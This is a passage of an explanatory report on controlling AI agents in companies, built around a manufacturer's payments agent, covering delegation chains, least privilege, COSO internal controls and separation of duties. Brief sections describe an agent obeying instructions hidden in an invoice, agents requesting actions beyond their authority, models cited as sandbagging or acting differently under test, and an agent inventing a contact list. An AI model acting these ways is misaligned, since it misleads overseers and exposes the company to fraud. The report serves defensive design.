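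Another exception is expertise, such as Ryo's knowledge of how flies walk or an experienced clerk's knowledge of a supplier. The company can hire and keep people who have it and ask them to write down what they know, but they will never write down all of it.

A more basic objection is that organizations act only through individuals. Somebody has to choose the $10,000 limit, and that person may be as busy and careless as any clerk. Moving control to the organization doesn't remove human error, but it gives the person deciding more time and help. The finance director sets the limit once, perhaps over a week, and can ask colleagues to check it for flaws, while the clerk has 48 seconds and nobody to consult.

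The drawback is that a mistake in a rule is repeated. If a rule wrongly allows invoices to be matched to old orders, the organization loses money every time that happens, not just once as it would if a clerk misjudged one invoice. Repetition also makes the mistake easier to find than a clerk's one-off slip, which an audit sample would probably miss. If the bad rule affects 1% of payments, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance, though the auditor still has to recognize the mistake.

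### Organizations can make reviewers worse

An organization can change a reviewer's conditions, but it is harder to predict whether the change will help. Green's survey of the research gives little reason to expect explanations to help, but the title of *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a gain. In that experiment, people without professional experience made simulated parole decisions with and without an AI recommendation, and then with explanations of the AI's fairness added. The two results are compatible, since explanations written to expose bias differ from those written to justify a prediction. The mixed results are a good reason for a company to follow Green's advice and test a new screen on its own staff before relying on it.

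A company can also push its reviewers in the wrong direction. The study often cited for this is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had performed well.

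About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favor women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. So human overseers didn't prevent the discrimination, even though they had been warned in advance. Yet even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers often overrode the AI to suit their own preferences.

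EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". This finding rests on interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the study's experiment, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Their accounts are believable, but 13 people are too few to show how common the attitude is. The experiment didn't test it, because the participants had no real employer to please.

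If the attitude is common, it supports the claim that organizations shape what reviewers do, but weakens the hope that they will do so well. For example, an accounts clerk whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time has a reason to approve doubtful invoices. Gaudeul and colleagues still recommend moving from individual overseers to an "integrated oversight system", with clear guidance on when to override the AI and someone to check the overrides for bias. That would help less against a prejudiced company than against a prejudiced reviewer, because the company would write the guidance.

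The argument therefore depends heavily on who is harmed when an agent fails. When the agent pays an invoice twice, the manufacturer loses its own money and has a strong reason to fix the problem. When a hiring agent turns down a qualified woman, she suffers most of the harm, and the employer may never find out. In such cases the third step holds only if courts, regulators or customers can make the company pay. How far the law does this is a separate question.

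### Everybody's job

The argument also assumes that a duty to prevent harm should go to whoever is best placed to prevent it. Without that assumption, the organization could have the power and bear the cost but not have the duty. The principle is sensible, and most people would apply it to a factory owner whose worker uses a dangerous machine. But an organization is made up of many people, and nobody may take responsibility for a duty that belongs to all of them, a problem usually called diffusion of responsibility.

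Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier sends the manufacturer new bank details. Purchasing, finance and IT share the duty to check them. Purchasing updates the register and assumes finance will phone the supplier to confirm. Finance assumes purchasing already has. IT, which runs the agent, assumes the register is correct. Nobody phones the supplier, and the agent pays the fraudster $8,000.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a philosophical reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They write that responsibility is "not a pie", so one party's share doesn't shrink when another party is responsible too. The person who directs an agent and the company that built it can each owe a full explanation for the same harm. On this view, purchasing can't excuse itself by blaming finance. The argument settles who has to explain the loss afterwards, but it doesn't assign anyone to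 phone the supplier beforehand. Baum and colleagues also exclude cases in which several people share the oversight, where diffusion of responsibility is most likely.

The practical answer is closer to Passi and Singh's advice to specify who can do what. The purchasing manager phones the supplier on the number already on file, and the software won't use the new bank details until the manager has recorded the call. A deputy does this when the manager is away. This arrangement again depends on an individual, but a person can reliably make one phone call for each change of bank details, which isn't true of checking 600 invoices a day. Neither Passi and Singh nor Baum and colleagues measured whether naming people in this way prevents diffusion, so the case for it rests on common sense.

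### Control on paper

Green's second stage, public approval, has no obvious equivalent in a private company. The people who approve the manufacturer's policy on agents will often be the people who wanted the agent. They may write a long policy, with roles, limits and a review schedule, that nobody follows. Such a policy would give the same false comfort that Green found in having an official click "approve", and it might be worse because a long document looks more serious than one person's approval.

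Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their own proposal could turn into it. Outsiders may find it hard to expose. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that an oversight arrangement is prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Proof is difficult partly because people disagree about the right answer. If the vendor and the employer have different ideas of fair hiring, nobody can simply count the overseer's mistakes.

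Payments are easier to test because people agree on what counts as a duplicate invoice. The manufacturer could submit 20 false invoices with known faults and count how many the agent pays. This would test the software limits, the clerk and the purchasing department together, whereas the planted errors in Anthropic's experiment tested only the person answering the prompt. Even a test this small would be better evidence than a policy document, though a company whose controls miss 14% of such invoices would still stop all 20 about 5% of the time.

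Companies can therefore adopt Green's demand for evidence, even if they can't adopt the public vote. But a company that grades its own test can choose faults that are easy to catch. Unless an outsider checks the test, Green's proposal gives private companies only about half of its protection.

### Replacing the reviewer with software

Someone could accept the criticisms of individual reviewers but argue that a company should replace them with better software instead of making the organization the unit of control. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and fatigue didn't affect it. Green partly agrees. He would let an algorithm make most or all of the decisions when they need little individual discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

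The Joint Research Centre's experiment is another argument for software. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. This probably overstates how good the AI was, since the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate test group. Still, the professionals who had the AI's advice earned no more than those who worked alone, because their overrides cancelled out any benefit from the advice.

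For routine invoices, then, removing the clerk is probably right. The finance director's rules already do this for about 570 of the 600.

In the same experiment, following the generic AI every time would have raised the professionals' earnings but also produced discrimination against women. The software was the better reviewer only if performance is all that matters, and software can't settle that question. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reached a similar view in a case study of credit lending, where it called human judgment "indispensable" in ambiguous cases. The study covers only one industry, and better models will presumably make some ambiguous cases routine. A classifier with access to the factory's production schedule, for example, might have detected that nobody needed the 200 bearings.

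Even with very good software, somebody at the company has to choose the classifier, decide how many harmless payments it may hold up, check it after each update, and deal with suppliers whose payments it blocks. Automated review can replace the clerk who reviews payments but not the finance director, so it is better understood as one of the organization's tools than as an alternative to the organization. However, if a classifier stopped nearly every bad payment, the manufacturer would have little reason to spend its budget on another committee.

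### Moving oversight ahead of the action

Baum and colleagues would keep the human overseer but have that person do much of the oversight work before the agent starts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. During one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. She cares a great deal about supervising students and would have objected to the pattern, though not to any single refusal. Periodically checking the totals would reveal the problem only after the students had lost their meetings.

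One proposed solution is for the person overseeing an agent to write a "normative agenda". In it, she sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. This last part preserves some oversight while the agent is running. She then lets the agent work, looks for patterns in what it did, and revises the agenda.

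The payments agent could produce the same kind of harm. Suppose it always pays suppliers who offer early-payment discounts first. Each choice saves money, but over a few months the small suppliers who can't afford discounts always get paid on the last possible day, and one of them stops delivering. A clerk approving individual payments would never see this pattern. An agenda could require the agent to pay small suppliers within 20 days, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem or noticed the pattern before the supplier stopped delivering.

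Baum and colleagues' proposal is strong, and it probably describes the overseer's job better than approval prompts do. However, it addresses when oversight should happen, while the four-step argument for the organization addresses who should be in charge of it. The two fit together fairly easily. The finance director may not know which suppliers are fragile, but the purchasing department does. The director may also leave, and the agent will still need an agenda afterward.

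Baum and colleagues accept that a person who has to write, inspect and revise an agenda without support will fail in practice. But their account covers a single person directing an agent, and they say it would need further work to cover cases where an institution is in charge. It therefore gives a company a good method for directing its agents, but doesn't explain how a finance director and a purchasing manager should answer for an agenda they wrote together.

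They also argue that an agenda works only if the agent's software can represent reasons as well as fixed rules, keep records that a person can read, and apply revisions promptly. They think current systems don't fully meet these conditions, and conclude that if high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively without them, organizations should postpone those deployments. Green similarly argued that some government algorithms shouldn't be used, whoever oversees them. The manufacturer could let the agent handle routine bills now but keep it away from changes to suppliers' bank details until a test shows that the controls work.

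## Delegation chains and permissions

An AI agent has no authority of its own. If the manufacturer's payments agent can change a supplier's bank details, someone at the company gave it that power, perhaps without noticing. The board authorizes the finance director to spend the company's money. The director authorizes a payments manager to pay suppliers, and the manager sets up the agent, which may start sub-agents to do parts of the job. This sequence of grants is called a delegation chain, and each person or body whose authority an agent acts on is called a principal.

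Surapani and colleagues trace the delegation chain from the user through the deploying company, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool that carries out the action. They distinguish holding a credential, such as a password or digital key, from having the authority to use it for a particular action. A clerk who finds the manager's password on a sticky note has no authority to make a $40,000 payment, but a system that checks only the password would allow it.

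### How authority narrows

The basic rule is that nobody can grant more than they hold. It helps to treat authority as a set of permitted actions. If A₀ is the board's authority and G₁ to Gₙ are the grants down the chain, each grant has to be a subset of the grantor's authority:

Gᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₋₁

The authority at the end of the chain is then whatever all the sets have in common:

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

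*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, narrows authority in this way at every step. The check is simple because the software only compares sets and verifies signatures.

The manufacturer's grants might look like this:

| Who receives the grant | Largest single payment | Payees | Grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | $500,000 | Any supplier | December 31 |
| Payments manager | $50,000 | Registered suppliers | September 30 |
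| Payments agent | $10,000 | Registered suppliers with an open order | June 30 |
| Sub-agent for packaging | $2,000 | Two packaging suppliers | March 31 |

In March, the sub-agent can pay an $1,800 packaging bill because the payment falls within all four grants. It can't pay one for $2,400, although the agent that started it could. The intersection's amount limit is the smallest in the chain, and its date limit is the earliest.

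The intersection is just the last grant as long as everybody follows the rule, but the company still needs the formula because grants change. Suppose the finance director cuts the payments manager's limit to $5,000 while the agent's own grant stays at $10,000. A system that checks the whole chain will refuse to pay an $8,000 invoice because the smallest limit is now $5,000, but one that checks only the agent's grant will pay it.

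*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, gives an example of the same mistake. A company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, somebody realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new figure. The seller is another company, so the buyer can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

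The remedy is to check the whole delegation chain again at every action. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for signed permissions that agents can pass on, has the software work back from the last link to the first without relying on earlier results. At each link, the software checks that the signature is valid, that the grant is no broader than the one before it, and that nobody has revoked the grant. If an agent tries to pass on more authority than it holds, the software treats the request as invalid rather than weighing whether to refuse it.

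Revoking one grant therefore cuts off everything below it. The company wants this after a fraud, but it can be awkward when the payments manager merely resigns and 600 invoices a day start piling up. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent line of authority remains valid. The manufacturer could more simply grant authority to the post of payments manager, with a named deputy, so that the chain stays valid after a resignation.

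### An agent on somebody's account

The easiest way to set up an agent is often to run it under an employee's account. If the payments manager does this, the agent inherits all the manager's permissions, including those to pay up to $50,000, open the payroll files, approve exceptions and email every supplier. This satisfies the subset rule, because every set is a subset of itself. A second rule, least privilege, forbids it by limiting each person or agent to the permissions the task requires.

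An agent that inherits a manager's permissions can do more damage when it makes a mistake. If an agent handling invoices misreads "clear the old items", it could delete payroll files. Its payments are recorded under the manager's name, so it is hard to tell which ones the manager made. The company also can't cut off the agent's access without locking the manager out. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to give agents their own accounts and permissions in the system that manages employees' accounts.

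Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, work out what a separate identity could look like. Each agent has its own identifier and cryptographic key, because two agents running the same model are otherwise hard to tell apart. In their example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it make trades of up to $50,000 between two dates. A trade is authorized if and only if it meets four conditions:

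- Alice owns the agent.
- She has granted it permission for that trade.
- The time falls between the start and end dates.
- Nobody has revoked the grant.

Ramil and colleagues prove that a digital wallet that checks these four conditions will trade only when all of them hold, assuming the underlying blockchain works correctly. This establishes that the wallet obeys the grant, but doesn't show whether $50,000 was a sensible limit. Their scheme also separates ownership from delegation, so Alice remains the accountable owner after the agent's permission expires.

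A narrow grant is safer still if the agent never sees the password, because then the agent can't leak it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vault software that holds the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them.

Longer chains are harder to oversee. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every system along a chain trace the authority back to the person who started it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that established login and access protocols can record who acted for whom, but they don't compute a narrower permission at each step. Five agents in a row can therefore hold far more authority than they need, even when the record of the chain is complete. This is mostly a nuisance inside one company, because the same IT department runs the agent, the supplier register and the payment software, and can build the checks itself.

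### Totals and combinations

The subset rule applies to one grant at a time, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of many permitted actions. With a limit of $10,000 per payment, 600 payments could total $6 million in a day without breaking any rule.

A daily budget helps only if all the agents share it. Suppose the payments agent may spend $300,000 a day and starts 50 sub-agents, each with a daily budget of $10,000. Each sub-agent's budget is well below the payments agent's, but together the sub-agents could spend $500,000. The payment software has to keep one running total and stop every sub-agent when that total reaches $300,000. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregates among the main unresolved gaps in controlling agents.

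Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that may read documents and send email, and so could email a confidential document to an outsider. At the manufacturer, an agent that reads contracts and writes to suppliers could reveal one supplier's prices to another. Preventing this requires a rule that depends on what the agent has already done, such as blocking outside email for the rest of a session once the agent has opened a contract.

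A company can also limit the length of the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contract between a person and an agent, and gives each grant a number K. K is how many levels down the agent's authority can be passed, so an agent with K = 0 can't pass it on at all. The manufacturer would probably want K = 1 for its payments agent, so that the agent can start sub-agents but those can't start their own.

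Sub-agents can also keep running with nobody in charge of them after someone shuts down the main agent that started them, a problem Reid and colleagues call orphaning. The shutdown signal should pass down the chain, and short expiry times are a good backup when it doesn't.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority at the direction of someone who lacks that authority.

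Agents are especially prone to this because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so it can mistake a sentence in an invoice for an instruction. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may have permission to read an email inbox, but anyone can write the text that arrives there. They propose that the software check, before each action, who holds the authority for it and where the content that prompted it came from.

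The misleading request can also come from another agent. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent without a permission can ask one that has it to act for it, and that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. They recommend that agents not treat a request from another agent as proof that somebody authorized it.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) limits a sub-agent to actions that both its parent agent and whoever made the original request are authorized to take. Software outside the agents computes the list of permitted actions at each handoff, so no agent can gain permission just by claiming to have it. If an intern in marketing asks the payments agent to settle a $9,000 invoice, the software refuses because the agent has the authority to pay it but the intern doesn't.

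This rule is sound but too strict for some ordinary work. A warehouse supervisor isn't allowed to make bank transfers, but the manufacturer wants the supervisor's confirmation of a delivery to trigger one. The manufacturer therefore has to record who may request a payment separately from who may make one.

Least privilege limits the damage when these checks fail. The manufacturer's agent has no permission to change bank details, so text in an invoice cannot make it change them. It could still pay a forged invoice that matches a genuine open order.

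### What carries over from managing people

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, looks at what companies can reuse from their long experience of delegating work to people when they delegate to AI agents.

They begin with the principal-agent problem, which arises when the person doing a job has different motives from the person who assigned it and can hide information. They think most current AI agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", though they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed or behaved differently when they detected a test. A poorly stated goal can cause similar problems without any hidden motive. If the manufacturer judges its agent by the share of invoices it pays on time, the agent may learn to pay doubtful ones.

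Companies deal with this partly through bonuses and the threat of dismissal when the work is done by employees. Reid and colleagues note that such deterrents don't apply to agents, which makes enforced limits more important. Tomašev and colleagues propose using an agent's track record as a partial substitute. New agents would have spending caps and mandatory supervision, and reliable ones would earn more freedom. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good record by taking only easy jobs. For example, paying ten thousand stationery bills correctly is very little evidence of how an agent will handle the purchase of a $400,000 machine.

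The second idea they borrow is span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively. They give no number for agents, because it depends on the task, the cost of errors and how reliable the agents are. For the manufacturer, it depends mainly on how many exceptions each agent produces. One agent's 30 exceptions already take up five hours of the clerk's eight-hour day, so the clerk can supervise only one agent. If better rules cut the exceptions to six per agent, or an hour's work, the clerk could supervise eight agents, though with no time to spare. The number of agents per supervisor is therefore a poor guide to whether they are properly supervised.

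The third idea is contingency theory, which holds that no single form of organization suits every situation. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a company should match an agent's authority to the task, based on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone can reverse it and how easy the result is to verify. An agent can have standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For riskier work, it should get a permission only when it needs one, for the duration of the task, and sometimes only after a person approves. The payments agent could keep permanent access to read purchase orders but receive permission to pay one invoice at a time.

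The advice is sensible, and most of it would be familiar to a good finance director. The paper doesn't test whether companies that follow its proposal have fewer accidents. Much of the rest of the paper concerns marketplaces where agents bid for jobs and post financial bonds, which are very different from an accounts department with one agent.

### Agents from different companies

A chain of grants works best when one company controls every link. Reid and colleagues organize their framework around what happens when it doesn't, and divide deployments into three tiers:

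- **Singular governance:** one organization runs all the agents and can impose any control it likes.
- **Federated governance:** several organizations' agents interact under shared rules, such as a marketplace's terms.
- **Open environments:** agents meet strangers' agents on the internet, with no common authority.

For each tier, the framework lists what can go wrong and who can prevent it. Within one organization, the deployer can fix most authorization problems by narrowing permissions at each step, rechecking them before each action and shutting down sub-agents along with their parent.

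When agents from different organizations make a deal, the main difficulty is that the deployer can't reverse it alone once it is complete, and the other side may already have shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues suggest that a person approve commitments above a set value, that both companies' agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before closing, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. The last two require the other side's cooperation. In the open tier, a company should assume that any agent it meets may be hostile. It can either restrict its own agent to a narrow job or deal only with agents that follow a shared standard.

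A company can change tiers without deciding to. If one of the manufacturer's suppliers starts using an agent to write and chase invoices, the payments agent is then dealing with another company's agent.

The framework's account of the second and third tiers is more about future systems than current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted people in several industries and found that companies rarely build systems of connected agents on purpose. They hadn't seen any organization deliberately link agents across several business functions. They don't prescribe particular controls, and leave each company to weigh the cost.

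### Instructions fade along the chain

Instructions pass down a delegation chain along with authority. The payments manager, for example, passes on the instruction "don't pay for any delivery the factory has disputed." If each handoff preserves the instruction 98% of the time, it survives n handoffs with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is about 90% after five handoffs, so roughly one job in ten runs without the instruction, and about 82% after ten.

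The 98% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that losses are independent and that no later agent restores what an earlier one dropped. Agents do sometimes ask for clarification, but Reid and colleagues cite one study in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier agents' errors, and another in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents.

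Agents can also introduce false information when they hand off work. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people kept telling them it wasn't real.

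A fixed form helps with both problems. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent as ordinary prose. The request doesn't mention a departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request has to use a form with a departure airport field, the booking agent sees that the field is empty and asks. Song also recommends that each handoff separate verified facts from guesses, so that a later agent can't treat a guess as established without checking it.

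Some instructions are too important to pass on as text. A spending limit written only in the agent's instructions doesn't bind the payment software. The model may lose track of it in a long task or give more weight to something it reads later. The agent's behavior can also change when the vendor replaces the model, even if nobody at the manufacturer has changed the instructions.

A permission stays in force however many agents a request passes through, because the payment software checks it outside the model. Song's design also forbids a refused agent from trying to get the same thing done through another tool or agent.

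Only some instructions can become permissions. "Don't pay for disputed deliveries" can become one if the factory records its disputes somewhere the payment software can read, but somebody would first have to turn "Be considerate to small suppliers" into a number, such as payment within 20 days.

### What narrow permissions cost

In a benchmark test reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that enforcement outside the model stopped far more harmful actions than written instructions did, but also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. At that rate, the manufacturer's software would hold up about 67 good invoices a day out of 600. At ten minutes each, the clerk would need about 11 hours to sort them out. The clerk doesn't have that much time and would probably start approving them without reading them, which would bring back the problem the limits were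 supposed to solve. Rules for invoices are easier to write than rules for a general-purpose agent, so the real rate should be lower, but the company ought to measure it before launch.

Permissions also need upkeep. If a company has 40 agents with five permissions each, and every permission expires quarterly, it has 800 renewals a year. At ten minutes each, that is about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. Expiry dates do little good if someone renews every permission without reviewing it. Longer grants for low-risk permissions, such as reading purchase orders, would leave more time to review the ones that let agents move money.

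Companies also lose the benefit of work they never give to agents. Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects stall at the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits an ordinary risk assessment, which also limits it to fairly procedural jobs. This is a loss if a more flexible agent would have done the work well, but that is hard to know in advance.

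The manufacturer can at least estimate whether a particular limit is too tight. Suppose that 12 of the clerk's 30 daily exceptions are invoices for $10,000 to $15,000 that look sound. Raising the agent's limit to $15,000 would save two hours a day, or 500 hours over 250 working days. At $40 an hour, that is $20,000 a year. If the clerk's review of those invoices prevents two bad payments a year, at $12,500 each, the lower limit is worth keeping. If it prevents only one, the company should raise the limit, unless the higher limit would attract more fraud.

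## Corporate internal controls applied to agents

A permission stops an agent from paying more than its limit, but somebody still has to choose the limit, question it and notice when it stops working. Companies have long done this for human employees through internal control, the processes that give an organization reasonable assurance that its operations, reports and legal compliance are in order.

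The most commonly used framework comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor. The current version dates from 2013 and groups 17 principles under five components:

| Component | What it covers | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Who is in charge, and what happens to people who ignore the rules | The board makes the finance director responsible for the payments agent |
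| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, including fraud | Finance and purchasing work out how a false invoice could get through |
| Control activities | The approvals, limits and checks themselves | The software blocks payments above $10,000 |
| Information and communication | Getting reliable records and warnings to the people who need them | The factory tells accounts which deliveries it disputes |
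| Monitoring activities | Testing whether the controls still work, and reporting failures | An auditor checks a sample of payments every month |

"Reasonable assurance" is a deliberately modest aim. The manufacturer could have three people check every $40 bill for printer paper, but their time would cost more than the mistakes. Even well-chosen controls fail when people misjudge something, conspire with each other or have enough power to ignore the rules.

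Most of the principles apply to an agent with little adjustment. Principle 3, for example, is that a company should establish who has authority and responsibility for what. Principle 9, to identify and analyze significant changes, is harder to follow, because a vendor can update the model inside the payments agent without anyone at the manufacturer noticing.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

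COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the framework to software that creates text, images or code, including agents. It classifies systems by what they do, because product names change too quickly. The eight capability types are:

- extracting data from documents
- cleaning and combining data
- processing and reconciling transactions
- coordinating workflows and carrying out tasks autonomously
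- forecasting and making judgments
- monitoring activity for anomalies
- retrieving and summarizing information
- working with a person, usually through chat

The payments agent does at least three of these jobs, since it reads invoices, processes transactions and carries out multi-step tasks. The finance director would therefore need to combine three lists of controls.

Every system should have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. An accounts clerk, for example, should not be the owner of an agent whose settings only IT can edit.

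COSO also recommends treating an AI system's outputs as claims that need validation. When the agent reports that an invoice matches order 4471, other software can check the supplier, price and quantity against the order. But if it reports that a delivery was satisfactory, somebody in the factory has to confirm it.

A person's approval doesn't necessarily count as validation. COSO gives the example of AI that matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI and needs to keep much the same evidence as it would for any other important financial control. If someone redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries, the company can keep less evidence. This distinction stops a company from presenting approval alone as an independent check.

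An appendix lists control considerations for each capability type. For autonomous task execution, they are mostly about how the agent routes work to people and systems:

- Assign a steward to each workflow, and define who must approve changes to it.
- Test how the agent routes unusual cases, and simulate changes before they go live.
- Require more than one person to approve a change to the configuration.
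- Check whether the agent's routing ever lets people approve their own work.
- Show users why the agent routed an item as it did, tell them when the logic changes, and give them a way to dispute it.
- Audit where the work went, and track how often people override or escalate the agent's decisions.

COSO illustrates these controls with an agent that assigns audit files to reviewers by expertise. One file went to a junior employee because it was mislabeled, so the workflow's steward added a second check for high-risk files.

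The list suits an agent that assigns work better than one that spends money. The list for transaction processing would be more useful to the manufacturer. It includes a validated confidence threshold for automatic posting, a queue for exceptions, locked settings and occasional manual reconciliation. Neither list covers sub-agents or a budget that several agents share, and COSO gives no evidence that companies following its guidance make fewer mistakes. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies not to treat the guidance as a prescriptive rulebook, which seems right given these gaps.

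### Separation of duties and approval limits

Separation of duties means whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. At the manufacturer, an employee who could register a supplier, enter its invoice and pay it could steal alone by inventing a supplier. If the purchasing department registers suppliers and the accounts department pays them, the thief needs an accomplice. Both departments also have a chance to catch an honest mistake.

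Someone setting up an agent can easily undo this separation by accident. If they let the payments agent update the supplier register to save the purchasing department some typing, that one agent can do everything the dishonest employee would need to do.

COSO also recommends that whoever configures an AI system not approve or review its outputs. If the payments manager can edit the agent's matching rules and also approves its exceptions, the manager could loosen a rule until a friend's invoices no longer count as exceptions, and nobody else would see those invoices.

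Approval limits, such as $10,000 for the agent and $50,000 for the payments manager, reserve larger decisions for more senior people. A supplier can get around the agent's limit by splitting an $18,000 bill into two of $9,000. The software should therefore add up a supplier's recent invoices before it applies the limit.

In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) built separation of duties into an agent for an investment fund. A portfolio manager uses the agent to submit a trade. Software outside the model compares the trade with the fund's mandate, which limits what the fund may hold, and clears the trade if it complies. If it doesn't comply and the manager requests an override, the software holds the trade until someone else approves it. Only compliance officers have permission to approve overrides.

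Yu, Rabhi and colleagues tested the software on one compliant trade and one that breached two limits, running each three times. It cleared the compliant trade and held the other every time. They didn't connect the agent to a real trading system or study whether compliance officers would make good decisions about the trades on hold.

In the same agent, software treats the model's output as a claim to be checked. Before an answer reaches the user, the software checks that every number in it came from the user's request or a data source. It sent back four drafts that contained figures the model had worked out itself. A similar check could stop the payments agent from reporting a total that isn't on any invoice.

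The manufacturer would have to define "submitter" carefully. If the payments manager starts the agent and then approves its exceptions, the records show the agent as requester and the manager as approver, even though one person is responsible for both steps. The software should count the manager as the submitter and send the exceptions to somebody else.

An agent could obtain approval to pay a genuine supplier and then send the money to a different account. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose preventing this by tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and payment method, and making it valid only once. They simulated 36 attacks, including changed recipients, expired authority and missing approvals. All 36 succeeded without an independent check, 20 succeeded when the checks were part of the software running the agent, and none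 succeeded with a separate control system. All three arrangements accepted the eight legitimate transactions.

Gong and colleagues point out that they expected perfect scores from a mandatory check, and they didn't use a live language model. The result is better evidence that the design works as intended than that it would stop a real fraudster, who may think of an attack outside the 36 tested.

### The three lines model

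Separation of duties divides a single transaction among several people. The three lines model divides responsibility for risk across the whole company. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, endorses it as a guide to who should do what:

- **First line:** operating managers own the risks in their work and control them. At the manufacturer, these are the finance director and the payments manager.
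- **Second line:** risk and compliance staff monitor those controls and challenge the managers. They might ask why the limit is $10,000, or why people override the agent twice as often as last quarter.
- **Third line:** internal auditors independently test what the managers and the risk staff have done, and report to the board.

The payments agent belongs to the first line because it does operating work. A second agent that the accounts department sets up to check it belongs there too, since the same managers configure both and want the invoices paid on time. Gong and colleagues also place their control system in the first line. They expect risk staff and auditors to use its records but reach their own conclusions.

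The model fits large companies better than small ones. According to conference slides from GLC Europe, people in small and medium-sized organizations often work in two lines at once. In a firm with 40 employees, the finance director might set the agent's limits, review them and investigate when something goes wrong. The IIA acknowledges that not every organization has to have internal auditors. A small firm could pay an outside accountant to test the agent twice a year. This is much cheaper than an internal audit department, but an error could continue for six months between tests.

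Larger companies could lose the benefit of three lines of defense if accounts, compliance and internal audit all use the same AI model. A false invoice that gets past the model in one department may get past it in all three.

### When two checkers share a blind spot

COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent AI models as one way to validate them. This is less useful the more the models miss the same errors.

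Suppose two agents check every invoice, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they tend to miss the same invoices, the share rises to 1% + 9% × r, where r is the correlation between their misses.

Let A equal 1 when the first agent misses a bad invoice and 0 when it catches it, and define B in the same way for the second agent. Each equals 1 with probability p. The product AB equals 1 only when both agents miss, so the chance of that is the average of AB. This average equals p² plus the covariance of A and B, a measure of how far they move together. Correlation, written ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A and B each have variance p(1 − p), so their covariance is ρp(1 − p), and

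P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

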